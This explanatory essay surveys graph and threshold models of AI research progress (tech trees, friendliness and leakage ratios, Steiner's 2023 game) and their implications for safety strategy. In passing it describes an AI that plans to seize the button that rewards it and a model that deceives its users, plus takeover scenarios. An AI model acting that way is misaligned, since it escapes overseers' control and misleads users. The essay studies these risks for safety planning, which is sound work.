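# Graph models of research progress toward transformative AI, and what they imply for safety strategy

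## What a graph model of research is

A graph model of research is a diagram of how discoveries depend on one another, together with rules for how quickly people make them. Each technology or research result is a point, or node, in the diagram. Arrows run from each node to the nodes it is a prerequisite for. Players of strategy games such as *Civilization* (1991) know this kind of diagram as a technology tree, or tech tree, in which researching one technology unlocks the next ones.

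Some writers on AI strategy have borrowed the picture. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023), for example, describes a tech-tree game. Many groups do AI research at the same time and for different reasons, and their work leads toward both systems that could do enormous good and systems that could do enormous harm. A published result may help people build both kinds. Whether it is good news depends on what people will build on it and who will build it first, which a graph can record.

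### Nodes, arrows and rates

For example, one prerequisite for a chatbot built on a large language model is the language model itself, a program that has learned the patterns of language from an enormous amount of text. At that stage the model only continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with another question. The chatbot therefore also needs a way to adjust the model's behaviour after this initial training. Researchers have at least two. They can train the model further on sample answers written by people, or they can use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. Fast, specialised chips help with all of these steps.

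The arrows into the chatbot node represent different kinds of prerequisite. The language model is a hard prerequisite, meaning that nobody can build this chatbot without one, however much they spend. A node with several hard prerequisites needs all of them. Sample answers and RLHF are alternative prerequisites, because either is enough, though developers often use both. Fast chips are a soft prerequisite, meaning that they speed up the work but aren't strictly necessary. The difference between soft and hard is a matter of degree. On chips a thousand times slower, a month of training would take 83 years, so for most purposes fast chips are effectively a hard prerequisite.

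To unlock a node is to make the discovery. The unlocking rate is the chance per unit of time that a group does so, given the effort it spends and the prerequisites it already has. At a rate of 0.1 per month, a group has roughly a 10% chance of success in the coming month and will wait ten months on average if nothing changes. With two prerequisites, a simple rule for the rate is:

rate = effort × (b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

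Here x₁ is 1 if the group has prerequisite 1 and 0 if it does not, and b₁ is the strength of that arrow; x₂ and b₂ are defined the same way for prerequisite 2. The term b₀ is the speed at which a group could reach the node with neither prerequisite. If b₀ is above zero, both prerequisites are soft. If b₀ is zero, they are alternatives: the group can't reach the node until it has one of them, and in this formula having both is faster still. Hard prerequisites are multiplied instead of added, so the formula becomes rate = effort × b × x₁ × x₂, and the rate is zero if either prerequisite is missing.

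The choice between these rules matters a lot for safety. If a dangerous technology has even one hard prerequisite, anyone who keeps that prerequisite undiscovered or secret can block the technology. If there are alternative routes, they would have to block all of them. If all the prerequisites are soft, they can only delay the technology.

*Emergence of innovations in networked populations with reputation-driven interactions* (2023) gives a strict case of hard prerequisites in its model of invention in a connected population. Inventors in the model start with six items and combine them three at a time. Only two of the 20 possible trios produce anything new. Each starts a line of further inventions, and every later step requires combining the previous invention with two other items. The final invention requires the two latest inventions from one line and the latest from the other.

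### Why "tree" is a misnomer

In a strict tree, branches split and never rejoin, so only one route leads to any node. The final invention in the six-item model breaks this rule because two lines merge there, and the chatbot breaks it too. Converging arrows can mean that an inventor needs everything at the tails of the arrows, as in the six-item model, or that each arrow is a separate route to the node.

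Eddie Lee, a researcher at the Complexity Science Hub (CSH), says in CSH's *A 'Speed Limit' for Innovation* (2025) that a species can have reached its current form by only one path of mutations. He compares technology, by contrast, to "a truss or scaffold, where many paths can lead to the same innovation", and imagines a world in which electric vehicles came before combustion engines. The model he built with Ernesto Ortega-Díaz has a parameter for this difference, which ranges from 0 for a pure tree to 1 for a truss. Their graph is theoretical, but other researchers have measured technology networks from patents.

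Although the name "tech tree" has stuck, the mathematically correct name is a directed acyclic graph. "Directed" means that the arrows have a direction, and "acyclic" means that following them never leads back to the starting point. Real research does have loops, since better chips make better AI, which engineers then use to design chips. A modeller can turn this loop into a long chain by giving each generation of chips and each generation of AI its own node.

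### Transformative AI, alignment and capabilities

The far end of the graph is where the stakes are. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), supplied the usual term for what lies there. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. A more detailed version lists three ways to qualify:

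- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing some technology that drives such a change.
- AI that could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or over half of world wages, at about the cost of human workers.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the change itself.

Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than "superintelligence", which is AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work. A system that was superb at a few sciences and poor at everything else might still be transformative. This looseness also makes the term vague. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) complain in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that it is far from clear what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. AI companies now use the term anyway. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative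 AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now writes that it expects such systems by 2028.

Whether their arrival goes well depends on a system's capabilities, meaning what it is able to do, and on its alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment as the work of creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separates alignment from capabilities by defining misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. The report adds that whose intentions count depends on the context. On this definition, a weak system can be badly misaligned and do little damage, while a very capable misaligned system is dangerous.

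The labels "alignment" and "capabilities" overlap when applied to research. RLHF is a method for making a model behave as people want, which is alignment, but it also helps turn a model that continues text into a product people pay for. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), one current definition of an aligned AI is one that reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Under that definition, improving alignment is the same as improving performance.

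Even under a stricter definition of alignment, alignment research can advance capabilities. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, notes that nobody can make good use of an unsafe or uncontrollable system for automated research or deployment, so unsolved alignment problems may hold capabilities back. A graph would represent this with arrows from alignment nodes to capability nodes. To judge whether unlocking a node is desirable, one therefore has to follow its arrows, because its label is a poor guide.

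### Differential progress

Differential progress means speeding up safety-relevant work relative to dangerous work, whatever happens to the total speed. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that a feasible technology with large commercial potential will probably get built, because no ban is completely watertight. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could destroy the biosphere. People can still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so he proposed slowing dangerous ones and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology should come before many independent powers have offensive nanotechnology.

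Bostrom also cared about the order in which whole fields advance. He wanted superintelligence early because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and because it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. One can accept his principle but doubt this application of it, which rests on a guess about which arrows exist between the fields.

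A little arithmetic shows why relative speed is the thing to watch. Suppose that the safe version of some technology has an unlocking rate of 1 per decade and the dangerous version a rate of 3, both constant and independent (the numbers are invented). The chance that the safe version comes first is its share of the total rate:

| Change | Safe rate | Dangerous rate | Chance that safe comes first | Average wait for whichever comes first |
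|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 25% | 2.5 years |
| Double both | 2 | 6 | 25% | 1.25 years |
| Double the safe rate | 2 | 3 | 40% | 2 years |
| Halve the dangerous rate | 1 | 1.5 | 40% | 4 years |

Doubling both rates makes everything happen sooner but doesn't change the odds. Doubling the safe rate improves the odds as much as halving the dangerous rate, but the first shortens the wait and the second lengthens it. Anyone who thinks extra years are valuable in themselves, for instance because governments need time to prepare, will prefer the slower option, though the definition of differential progress doesn't favor either.

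Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) present a later version of the idea in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, adding substitutes for risky technologies to the things worth speeding up. They say the approach works only where people can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives relative to others, which they judge is sometimes possible.

### Frontier, lead and the questions to ask

Where several groups compete, the frontier is the most advanced position any of them has reached, and a lead is the distance or time by which one group is ahead of the next. Both are easy to determine on a single scale but not in a graph, where two laboratories may each hold nodes that the other lacks. The same problem affects measured leads. Casper and colleagues report estimates that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, with the gap varying by capability.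 A group that publishes a result loses its lead on that node, because its competitors then have the result too.

The graph models of AI research, and the simpler models around them, are toys. The 2023 post calls its own game a toy and says that nobody knows the real tech tree exactly. Modellers choose the nodes, arrows and rates themselves, to lay out an argument about whether a cautious laboratory in such a world would do better to race ahead, hang back or work on something else. A reader who disagrees with the answer can look for the assumption that produced it. Because the rates are invented, the models can't be used to predict when transformative AI will arrive.

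Three questions make it possible to compare such models:

1. What does progress consist of? It might be a running total of work done, a distance along a track, or a set of unlocked nodes. With a total or a distance, all that matters about a piece of research is how much it adds. With a set of nodes it also matters which piece it is.
2. What do the competitors want? They may be after profit, knowledge for its own sake, being first, or a safe outcome, and the same graph can play out very differently depending on the mix.
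3. What should a safety-focused actor do when it is ahead, and what when it is behind? Such an actor is a researcher, laboratory or state whose first aim is that somebody reaches aligned superintelligence before anybody reaches the unaligned kind. An actor that is well ahead can choose which nodes to open and which to leave alone. One that is behind has to work with whatever the leaders are likely to build.

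## Research as two running totals: the threshold model of 2015 and the state space of 2020

The simplest models of research progress track only amounts of work left to do, without nodes or arrows. *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Ozzie Gooen and Justin Shovelain, 2015) uses two such amounts. F is the research remaining before anyone can build friendly AI (FAI), an older name for aligned AI. G is the research remaining before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do every intellectual task a human can. The outcome depends on which amount reaches zero first, because Gooen and Shovelain expected the first AGI to be unfriendly unless its builders already understood how to make it friendly. They therefore counted ordinary AGI research as progress toward disaster.

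In graph terms, the model keeps one yellow node and one red node, and reduces all the research leading to them to two distances. Gooen and Shovelain don't define a unit of research precisely, but they assume that the two kinds are comparable, and they think F is probably much larger than G.

### The two ratios

The friendliness ratio is F/G. If F is 2000 and G is 200, the ratio is 10, and from now on the world has to produce more than ten units of friendly research for every unit of AGI research. A single project also has a friendliness ratio, which is the friendly research it produces divided by the AGI research it produces. The leakage ratio is the inverse, or the AGI research produced per unit of friendly research.

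A project is beneficial on balance, in this model, if its own friendliness ratio is higher than F/G. To see why, suppose that it produces a units of friendly research and b units of AGI research. It leaves F − a and G − b still to do, and it has improved the world's position if

(F − a)/(G − b) < F/G

Multiplying out gives aG > bF, or a/b > F/G. A project can therefore make things worse even if it does more good than harm, unit for unit. Gooen and Shovelain give three examples for a world where F/G is 10. A rat simulation with a ratio of 6 fails the test, even though it produces some safety research. A mathematics paper at 11 and technical advocacy for friendly AI at 14 both pass. If G were 20, F/G would be 100 and all three would fail.

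### What it would take to win

The second half of the model concerns a venture, meaning a group or a set of cooperating groups that wants to make sure friendly AI comes first. The full list of assumptions is now:

1. There is some amount of research, G, that is enough to produce unfriendly AI.
2. There is some amount of research, F, that is enough to produce friendly AI.
3. If the world completes G first, it gets unfriendly AI. If it completes F first, it gets friendly AI.
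4. Each kind of research proceeds at a fairly constant rate.
5. The venture's rates and the outside world's rates don't influence each other.

Write Fᵢ and Gᵢ for the friendly and AGI research that the venture produces each year, and Fₑ and Gₑ for what everyone else produces. The world completes friendly AI after F/(Fᵢ + Fₑ) years and unfriendly AI after G/(Gᵢ + Gₑ) years. The venture needs the first number to be smaller:

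F/(Fᵢ + Fₑ) < G/(Gᵢ + Gₑ)

Cross-multiplying and solving for the venture's own friendly research gives the condition:

Fᵢ > (F/G) × (Gᵢ + Gₑ) − Fₑ

Suppose again that F = 2000 and G = 200, and that the outside world produces 10 units of friendly research and 20 units of AGI research a year (invented rates). Without the venture, unfriendly AI arrives in 10 years and friendly AI would take 200. For friendly AI to come first, the venture has to produce more than 10 × 20 − 10 = 190 units of friendly research a year, plus another 10 for every unit of AGI research it leaks.

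Leakage also brings the deadline forward. If the venture leaks a fixed fraction of what it produces, the numbers look like this:

| AGI research leaked per unit of friendly research | Friendly research the venture must exceed each year | Years until unfriendly AI at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 380 | 5.1 |
| 0.09 | 1900 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | No amount is enough | – |

The total work the venture has to do stays between 1900 and 2000 units across the rows, but the time available for it falls by 90%. At a leakage ratio of 0.1, each unit of friendly research creates the need for another, so the venture never catches up.

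Delay also makes the test stricter. After one year without a venture, F is 1990 and G is 180, so F/G rises to about 11.1 and the mathematics paper no longer passes. The advocacy project stops passing after about three years. Gooen and Shovelain warn in general terms that if friendly research takes too long, the acceptable leakage may become so low that almost no new research is safe.

They call their own illustrative numbers "a bit depressing", since with an F/G of 10 a venture that leaks nothing needs about ten times the whole world's output of AGI research. They suggest the outlook could be better if F is surprisingly low or G surprisingly high, or if AGI research has reached diminishing returns, which would make a unit of friendly research take less effort than a unit of AGI research. Leaked research also matters only if it reaches the people who will eventually build AGI, so safety groups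 can share risky results among themselves as long as nobody passes them on. Under the model, leading and trailing groups should therefore both choose projects with low leakage and be careful about publishing the rest.

### Compared with what?

In 2022 Ryan Carey proposed a more permissive rule. In his model, each researcher contributes to both safety and capabilities, and things go well if the ratio of the world's total safety research to its total capabilities research is high enough. Nobody knows how much of either is necessary, so anything that raises the ratio raises the chance of success. A project therefore helps if its own ratio is higher than the rest of the world's. For example, if 3% of the world's AI research effort goes to safety, even a project that is half capabilities work would help, because its ratio is far higher.

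Carey concluded that a typical safety researcher should worry a bit less about contributing to capabilities and a bit more about whether they are contributing enough to safety. He made exceptions for people who might have an unusually large effect on capabilities, for instance by fixating on dangerous schemes outside current paradigms or by working out where AI progress comes from.

The two rules can disagree about the same project. Suppose that a project yields 6 units of friendly research and 1 unit of AGI research in the world of the earlier example. (This arithmetic is new and comes from neither Carey nor Gooen and Shovelain.)

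| | Before the project | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly research remaining (F) | 2000 | 1994 |
| AGI research remaining (G) | 200 | 199 |
| F/G | 10 | 10.02 |
| Years to friendly AI at outside rates | 200 | 199.4 |
| Years to unfriendly AI at outside rates | 10 | 9.95 |
| Friendly research per year needed for a tie | 200 | 200.4 |

The outside world produces half a unit of friendly research per unit of AGI research, so a project that produces 6 units per unit of AGI research passes Carey's test easily. It brings friendly AI 0.6 years nearer and unfriendly AI only 0.05 years nearer. It fails the other test because its ratio of 6 is below the threshold of 10. After the project, the world would need slightly more friendly research per year than before to finish in time.

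Carey's rule tests whether a project improves on what everyone else is doing, while the F/G rule tests whether it makes winning easier for someone who intends to do much more friendly research later. In this example, improving on what everyone else is doing achieves nothing by itself, because friendly AI still comes 189 years too late.

The rules give the same answer when the outside world's ratio of friendly to AGI research equals F/G. This is also the condition for both totals to reach zero at the same moment, so the rules disagree only when one side is clearly ahead. But a single small project can change the outcome only in a close race, and which rule is right depends on why the race would be close. If it's close because the world eventually switches to doing far more safety research, the average that a project has to beat will be high, and something like the stricter rule is right. One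 reply to Carey made roughly this point. If it's close because friendly AI turns out to be much easier than people thought, then F/G was always low and Carey's rule is right. Someone who is unsure should want a ratio somewhere between the two. Gooen raised a simpler doubt in response to Carey, which was that if the average participant is doing a lot of harm, a project that does less harm than average isn't necessarily doing good.

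### Two totals as a map

*State Space of X-Risk Trajectories* (Kristoffersson and Shovelain, 2020) turned the two totals into coordinates. An x-risk, or existential risk, is a risk of human extinction or some other permanent catastrophe. In the model, the world is a point on a map, with its distance from unfriendly AI on the horizontal axis and its distance from friendly AI on the vertical axis. As research advances, the point moves, usually toward both axes. If either coordinate drops below zero, the world enters the corresponding future and stays there.

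In the running example, the world starts 200 units across and 2000 up. Outside research moves it 20 units left and 10 down each year, so after ten years it reaches unfriendly AI while still 1900 units from friendly AI. To reach friendly AI first, its path has to be steeper on average than the straight line from the starting point to the origin, which has slope F/G.

Siebe Rozendal drew the same conclusion in a comment on the post, noting that it undercuts the common-sense view that research is good if it advances a field more toward a good outcome than toward a bad one. With distances of 100 to friendly AI and 10 to unfriendly AI, he suggested, a funder might refuse any project with a ratio below 10, as well as any project with at least a 1% chance of covering all 10 units toward unfriendly AI in a single step. He doubted that anyone could enforce such a policy cheaply, and added that researchers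 who apply it to themselves should allow for their optimism about their own projects.

The map has some advantages over a ratio alone. Two people can agree on how a research programme would bend the world's path but disagree about whether to fund it, because one thinks unfriendly AI is much nearer and the path won't bend in time. The map lets them see that they disagree about the starting point. It also separates speed from direction. Another commenter, Adam Shimi, pointed out that research into faster hardware or cloud computing moves the world faster along its existing path, whereas safety research turns the path, and Kristoffersson confirmed that this was the intended reading.

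Kristoffersson and Shovelain also drop the assumption of constant rates. They allow for probability distributions over where the world is and how it moves, something like a random walk that drifts in one direction. A few discrete insights might move the world forward suddenly after years of slow movement. They leave open what distance means, listing work hours, bits of information, computing time, calendar time and probability as candidates. The choice matters because two discoveries that require the same number of work hours could have very different probabilities. The post doesn't estimate where the world is on the map, so for now people can use it to describe their disagreements but not to resolve them.

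### Fuel tanks and rules of thumb

Safety researchers have also used the two totals informally. The LessWrong user Raemon described a picture he got from the researcher Andrew Critch in conversation, with one fuel tank for capabilities and another for alignment. Many pieces of research add fuel to both tanks in different proportions, and humanity loses if the capabilities tank fills up first. This is the threshold model counted upwards, with F and G as the space left in the tanks.

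*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* (2023) keeps the ratio between the two kinds of progress but drops the running totals. According to the post, most alignment techniques for present-day AI bring powerful AI somewhat nearer and also make it more likely to go well, so it's a mistake to sort them into safe and unsafe. On this view, the fair complaint about RLHF is that it speeds up AI progress too much for the kind of alignment it provides, because that kind helps sell products but does little to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

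The post's author also warns that safety-minded researchers who join AI companies tend to look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for something just good enough to describe favourably to their acquaintances. The author expects better choices from people who have many ideas and drop them readily than from people attached to one big idea. This advice is sensible, but the post gives no threshold for a good ratio. Because the ratio compares time lost with probability gained, setting a threshold requires knowing how much probability a year is worth.

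### Can anyone measure it?

Readers of the 2015 paper immediately complained about this kind of problem. One dismissed its equations as "mere ornamentation" because nobody had measured F or G. A co-author agreed that the theory would be much more useful once somebody estimated actual leakage ratios, and said the equations were meant to prepare for that.

*My simple model for alignment vs capability* counts a result as one alignment path if it is good enough to get a name and either later alignment research refers to it or somebody applies it to a real system. Capability paths are counted the same way, so a paper that uses the result to cut training time counts as one capability path. This method gives a minor speed-up the same weight as a fundamental advance, and it works only after other people have used the research, which is too late for a researcher deciding whether to publish. Elliot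 Mckernon's 2023 write-up of Shovelain's later thinking about research into the inner workings of AI models, *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, offers rules of thumb instead of ratios, such as switching to a safer topic or sharing results selectively.

### Shared insights and work that can't be hurried

A second objection would apply even if someone could measure everything. One commenter said that the model resembled a video game in which players collect research points, whereas real research needs particular insights, some of which friendly and unfriendly AI probably share. A defender of the paper correctly answered that F and G can overlap, since an insight worth 20 units toward each reduces both totals by 20. But that insight has a ratio of 1, so it fails the test in a world where F/G is 10. If friendly AI is impossible without it, somebody has to find it anyway,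 and the useful questions are when they should find it and who else should hear about it. A graph such as the tech-tree game of 2023 can help answer those questions, while a running total can't.

*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* makes a similar point about newer proposals to speed up only the AI skills that would help alignment research. Present AI systems are poor at messy conceptual reasoning and unreliable where nobody can check the answer. These weaknesses hold back AI research in general as well as alignment research, so fixing them may speed up both. The post's example is the instruction to think step by step, which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers but, by its account, led to reasoning models.

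Another problem, which a commenter called jessicat pointed out, is that some advances have to come one after another, so each extra researcher adds less in a given year. Gooen replied that the paper measures the significance of research, not the effort behind it, and that he preferred to start with a simple model and add to it later. His reply defends the definition of F but not the venture condition, which requires a certain amount of research per year. Suppose that 300 of the 2000 units must be done in sequence and that nobody can do more than 20 of them a year, so they take at least 15 years. If unfriendly AI is 10 years away, the venture loses even if it can do the other 1700 units in a week.

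In such a world calendar time is scarcer than research, so a project with a good ratio may still not be worth doing. A project that yields 100 units of ordinary friendly research and leaks 5 units of AGI research has a ratio of 20, twice the ratio the rule requires. But it also brings the deadline forward by three months, and no amount of parallel work can recover that time. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* adds that some safety plans aren't research. Campaigning for a pause and developing ways to verify how others use their computing power both take time, and faster AI progress leaves less time for them.

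### What if friendly AI is mostly an AGI problem?

jessicat's main objection was to the idea that F is a large separate body of work. On her view, the aim of friendly AI research is to reduce the problem to an AGI problem: to find a design that would be friendly if only one had sufficiently capable components to put in it. As an example she took a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that one might be able to implement with reinforcement learning. She wasn't sure that it would work, but if it did, every advance in reinforcement learning would bring friendly AI closer. And she expected finding such a reduction to take less work than building AGI.

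Gooen answered that the model could accommodate this by treating F as the work of finding the reduction, plus any extra capabilities it turned out to need, and that it would be good news if this was easy. jessicat agreed that the framework could still work but split the problem into two stages. In the first, researchers look for the reduction, which leaks little and takes less work than AGI. In the second, they develop the capabilities it requires. By then almost all the remaining work is AGI research, leakage is very high, and the world is practically certain to be able to build unfriendly AI before friendly AI. She recommended developing these capabilities in secret and not letting too many people have them for too long.

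The prospect alarmed Gooen, who wrote that the tools for building an AGI would be the most dangerous secrets of all time and doubted that anybody could keep them for more than 20 years. He thought it more likely that the world would complete F first than that a private group would complete G, hide it, and then complete F, though he considered both unlikely. He advised starting with the projects that need no secrecy and being as close as possible to friendly AI by the time the dangerous capabilities exist.

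He said he trusted the third assumption least. It implies that the outcome is decided when somebody completes G, as if the first AGI would immediately either kill everyone or bring about utopia. He conceded that the model "isn't very useful" if people have a long time to work with an AGI while it develops and can make it friendly along the way.

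## The tech-tree game of 2023

Charlie Steiner came up with the tech-tree game largely in reaction to ratios and running totals. He wrote in a comment that those models summarise the results of choosing between research projects but didn't help him summarise his reasoning. His post, *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, appeared in May 2023.

### The board and the players

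The board is a technology graph, and play moves from left to right. Blue nodes are academic results, green nodes make money, red nodes are superintelligent AI that turns out badly, and yellow nodes are superintelligent AI that turns out well. Steiner gives no formula for the unlocking rates, but the arrows behave like soft prerequisites of different strengths.

As soon as anyone unlocks a red or yellow node, the hastiest AI researchers start building that system. A safety-focused player therefore wins if humanity unlocks a yellow node before a red one. Gooen's least trusted assumption is that the first AGI settles the outcome. Steiner makes a similar assumption, but only asks readers to "pretend" that it's true.

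There are four kinds of player:

| Player | Aim |
|---|---|
| Pure research | Unlock as many nodes as possible |
| Profit | Be the one who unlocks a green node |
| Haste | Unlock the nearest red or yellow node, whichever it is |
| Beneficial AI | Get humanity to a yellow node before a red one |

The game would be trivial if everyone were a beneficial-AI player, since they would all head for yellow and avoid red. None of the other types of player is trying to cause a disaster, but a pure researcher will unlock a prerequisite of a red node because it's interesting, a profit-seeker will do so if it leads to a green node, and a hasty player will go straight to red if red is closer. Even the players who want beneficial AI find it hard to coordinate.

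### Who decides the colours?

One reader of the post pointed out that a node's colour depends on more than the AI design. Suppose no AI could take over the world with the computers of 2023, however good its algorithms. An AI would have to wait for better chip factories, so in 2023 every node would arguably be yellow. The colour also depends on how many factories and armies use autonomous robots, and how many people have AI companions. The reader allowed that an AI might persuade people to build the chip factories, or that people might build them anyway, in which case the node would be red, or red with some probability. Another reader replied that the hardware of 2023 was already well past the danger point and that only the lack of a good enough algorithm was preventing disaster.

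Adding chip factories and robots to the game as nodes with arrows into the red ones would answer part of this objection, because a design would then be dangerous only in combination with them. Social conditions, such as people's attachment to AI companions, are harder to represent as nodes because nobody unlocks them on a particular day.

Players may also disagree about colours. When a reader asked whether the model could handle this, the reply was that treating the disagreement as uncertainty about the graph would help to some extent, but that there was no complete solution. According to the reply, people should let others sway them, both because others' views are evidence and for social and practical reasons, but should sometimes go ahead anyway. That advice is reasonable for one careful group but riskier for twenty, because if each goes ahead whenever it judges a node to be yellow, the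 most optimistic group decides for everybody.

### Playing from strength and from weakness

Steiner thinks the basic game is fairly easy to play well. A strong player should take the shortest path that reaches a yellow node without passing too close to a red one.

Suppose there are two routes to yellow. The short one goes through a node that also has a strong arrow to red, and the long one avoids that node. Opening the node may bring a player close to yellow, but it brings everyone else who learns of it just as close, and red may be equally near for them. A player with a large lead has time for a detour, but only a limited one, because the others keep exploring and may find their own way to red. The leader should therefore take the shortest route that stays clear of red.

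A weak player can't follow this advice, because it can't complete any route on its own before the other players finish a different one. It can instead predict where the dominant paradigm (the approach most AI researchers follow) will end up, and do research that helps the yellow nodes in that region more than the red ones. Even a beautiful safe design is of little use to it in a part of the graph where nobody else works, because nobody will supply the remaining prerequisites.

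A researcher in the August 2023 discussion *Alignment and capabilities* reasoned this way, though he didn't put it in terms of the game. He doubted that dangerous AI would look much like a language model trained with RLHF. He expected it to learn more like a human brain, with a reward function in the role of innate drives such as hunger and pain, so he worked on which drives would make such an AI honest and kind. He said that almost nobody else was working on this, and that companies could make a great deal of money without solving it, just as a high-functioning sociopath can be very competent. In the game, this problem is a prerequisite of yellow but not of green, so profit-seekers have no reason to unlock it.

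The person he was talking to objected that the leading AI companies were already trying hard to make their models honest and cooperative. He answered that they were doing it for language models, which are a different kind of system. So two weak players can follow the same strategy but do quite different research because they guess differently about where the field is going. The newer proposals in *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, for instance, follow the same strategy but bet on language models. If a player guesses wrong, much of its work may be wasted.

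### Four complications

Steiner adds four wrinkles to the basic game.

**Politics.** A player may choose research for its effect on people's opinions about AI safety or on government regulation. This research changes how players behave, not the graph. For example, a convincing demonstration that a model deceives its users might bring no yellow node closer, but it could lead governments to restrain the hasty players.

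A player who publishes gains money and prestige, which speed up its later research, and other players can build on the result. Withholding mainly helps a player who is already strong and doesn't want competitors to overtake it on the way to a nearby red node. Profit-seekers withhold because a competitor might beat them to a green node.

**Uncertainty.** Nobody has an accurate map, so long chains of planned research are unreliable and players have to rely on rules of thumb that use information close at hand. One commenter thought that alignment researchers should read more of the mainstream literature, because it contains hints about the next leaps in capability and gives a better sense of their order. Uncertainty is another reason not to publish, because a project that looks good at the start may look bad by the time it's finished, once the researcher has learned more about the graph.

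Organisations are good at different things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that has worked on the theory of aligned AI, is in Steiner's words "not just a small OpenAI". A player that is far behind overall may still be the fastest at a few nodes, which makes it harder to divide players into strong and weak.

He also warns that drawing actual technology graphs may help some people think about strategy, but that others may find different approaches more useful.

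### Good, bad and dual-use technologies

Steiner defines a good technology as one that would improve the safety-focused player's chance of winning if somebody unlocked it for free, given the state of the game and all the players' policies. A bad technology would reduce that chance.

The words "for free" separate the value of having a result from the work needed to get it. A good technology may not be worth working on, for instance because other players are about to unlock it anyway. In *Alignment and capabilities*, the researcher who studied drives said that he and most people he knew avoided technical problems that the field would almost certainly solve by default.

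Whether a technology is good or bad to unlock can depend on the state of the game. Suppose that a red node needs only a powerful planning system, while a yellow node needs the same system plus a theory of how to give it safe goals. Unlocking the planning system before the theory is bad because it lets players reach the red node but not the yellow one. Once players have the theory, unlocking the planning system lets them reach either node, which may well be good if the most careful player is ahead. A running total of progress would count the planning system equally in both cases.

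The players' policies matter for the same reason. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* makes this point without a graph, arguing that the effect of an idea, even a technical advance in alignment, depends on who receives it and what they choose to do with it.

In Steiner's sense, a technology is dual-use if it is an important prerequisite of both good and bad future technologies. This differs from two common uses of the term:

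| Sense of "dual-use" | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Can people use the technology itself for both good and harm? | Nuclear technology, for electricity or bombs |
| Common in AI alignment | Does it advance both alignment and capabilities? | A training method that makes a chatbot more obedient and more useful |
| Graph | Is it an important prerequisite of both good and bad later technologies? | The planning system above |

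Applying the ordinary test requires knowing only what the technology does. The 2026 position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* applies it to alignment methods. It argues that anyone who can stop a model from producing harmful text can use the same methods for censorship and manipulation. That danger exists even if the methods lead to no further technology.

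The common alignment test is looser than the graph test because people usually judge "alignment" and "capabilities" by what a method does for present systems. A method could improve both in today's chatbots and have no bearing on superintelligence. One commenter disliked the term "dual-use" and said the real danger was "gain-of-function" research, a virology phrase he used for anything that makes out-of-control, power-seeking AI more likely. That phrase describes the bad technologies, but "dual-use" is more accurate for the difficult cases, which also help with good AI.

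### How alignment work ends up helping others

Steiner suggests working out where a result might lead by asking whether other people would also like to use it, and how it could be used for purposes unrelated to alignment. The answers differ for two kinds of research.

Some alignment research is dual-use because of what it is meant to do. Steiner's main example is RLHF, since a better way to direct an AI also makes a better product. Steiner mostly accepts the argument that such research is fairly harmless because a method good enough to make bad AI feasible should also be good enough for building good AI. But Steiner adds that alignment research can make it more profitable to build larger models and systems that plan in the real world, so people may reach bad AI before they understand how to build good AI.

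He illustrates the danger with a system that gets a reward whenever a person presses a button. While the system is weak, the button is a good way to make it do its tasks, and this makes it valuable. Once the system is clever enough, it plans to take control of the button. He regards more abstract work, such as what it means for an AI to share human values, as less useful to other people, and wants it to stay ahead of the practical work.

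Other research is only a step towards alignment. An alignment plan may require a robust system, meaning one that behaves well on unusual inputs. Someone else can use the robustness work to make AI perform well in new areas and ignore the rest of the plan. Steiner worries little about such work making existing products 5% better and much more about it unlocking entirely new capabilities.

The two kinds can mix. AutoGPT, a 2023 program, had a language model pursue a goal by splitting the goal into subtasks, and the program worked only to the extent that the model did each subtask faithfully. Aligning the parts better may therefore make the whole system more capable, but it doesn't ensure that the system's own goals are aligned.

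### Would anyone notice one more paper?

Steiner argues that one more paper from a safety researcher can still affect capabilities progress, even though many people already work on capabilities, because the number doing relevant work is much smaller than it looks. He also cites the precedent of RLHF, which Christiano worked on for alignment before profit-seeking researchers did.

He starts with 300,000 AI workers and 300 alignment workers. One person's contribution is negligible among 300,000, but most of those workers have nothing to do with robustness. The 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so a good paper would be about a fiftieth of the sub-field. Many of those 50 papers offered simple tricks for present-day language models that nobody meant to be part of an AGI. A researcher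 who takes superintelligence seriously wants a different kind of robustness, one more relevant to both aligning and building a superintelligence. Allowing for that, he puts the effective crowd at about 10.

The numbers aren't equally solid:

| Number | What it stands for | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | All AI workers | A loose figure, to which he adds "or whatever" |
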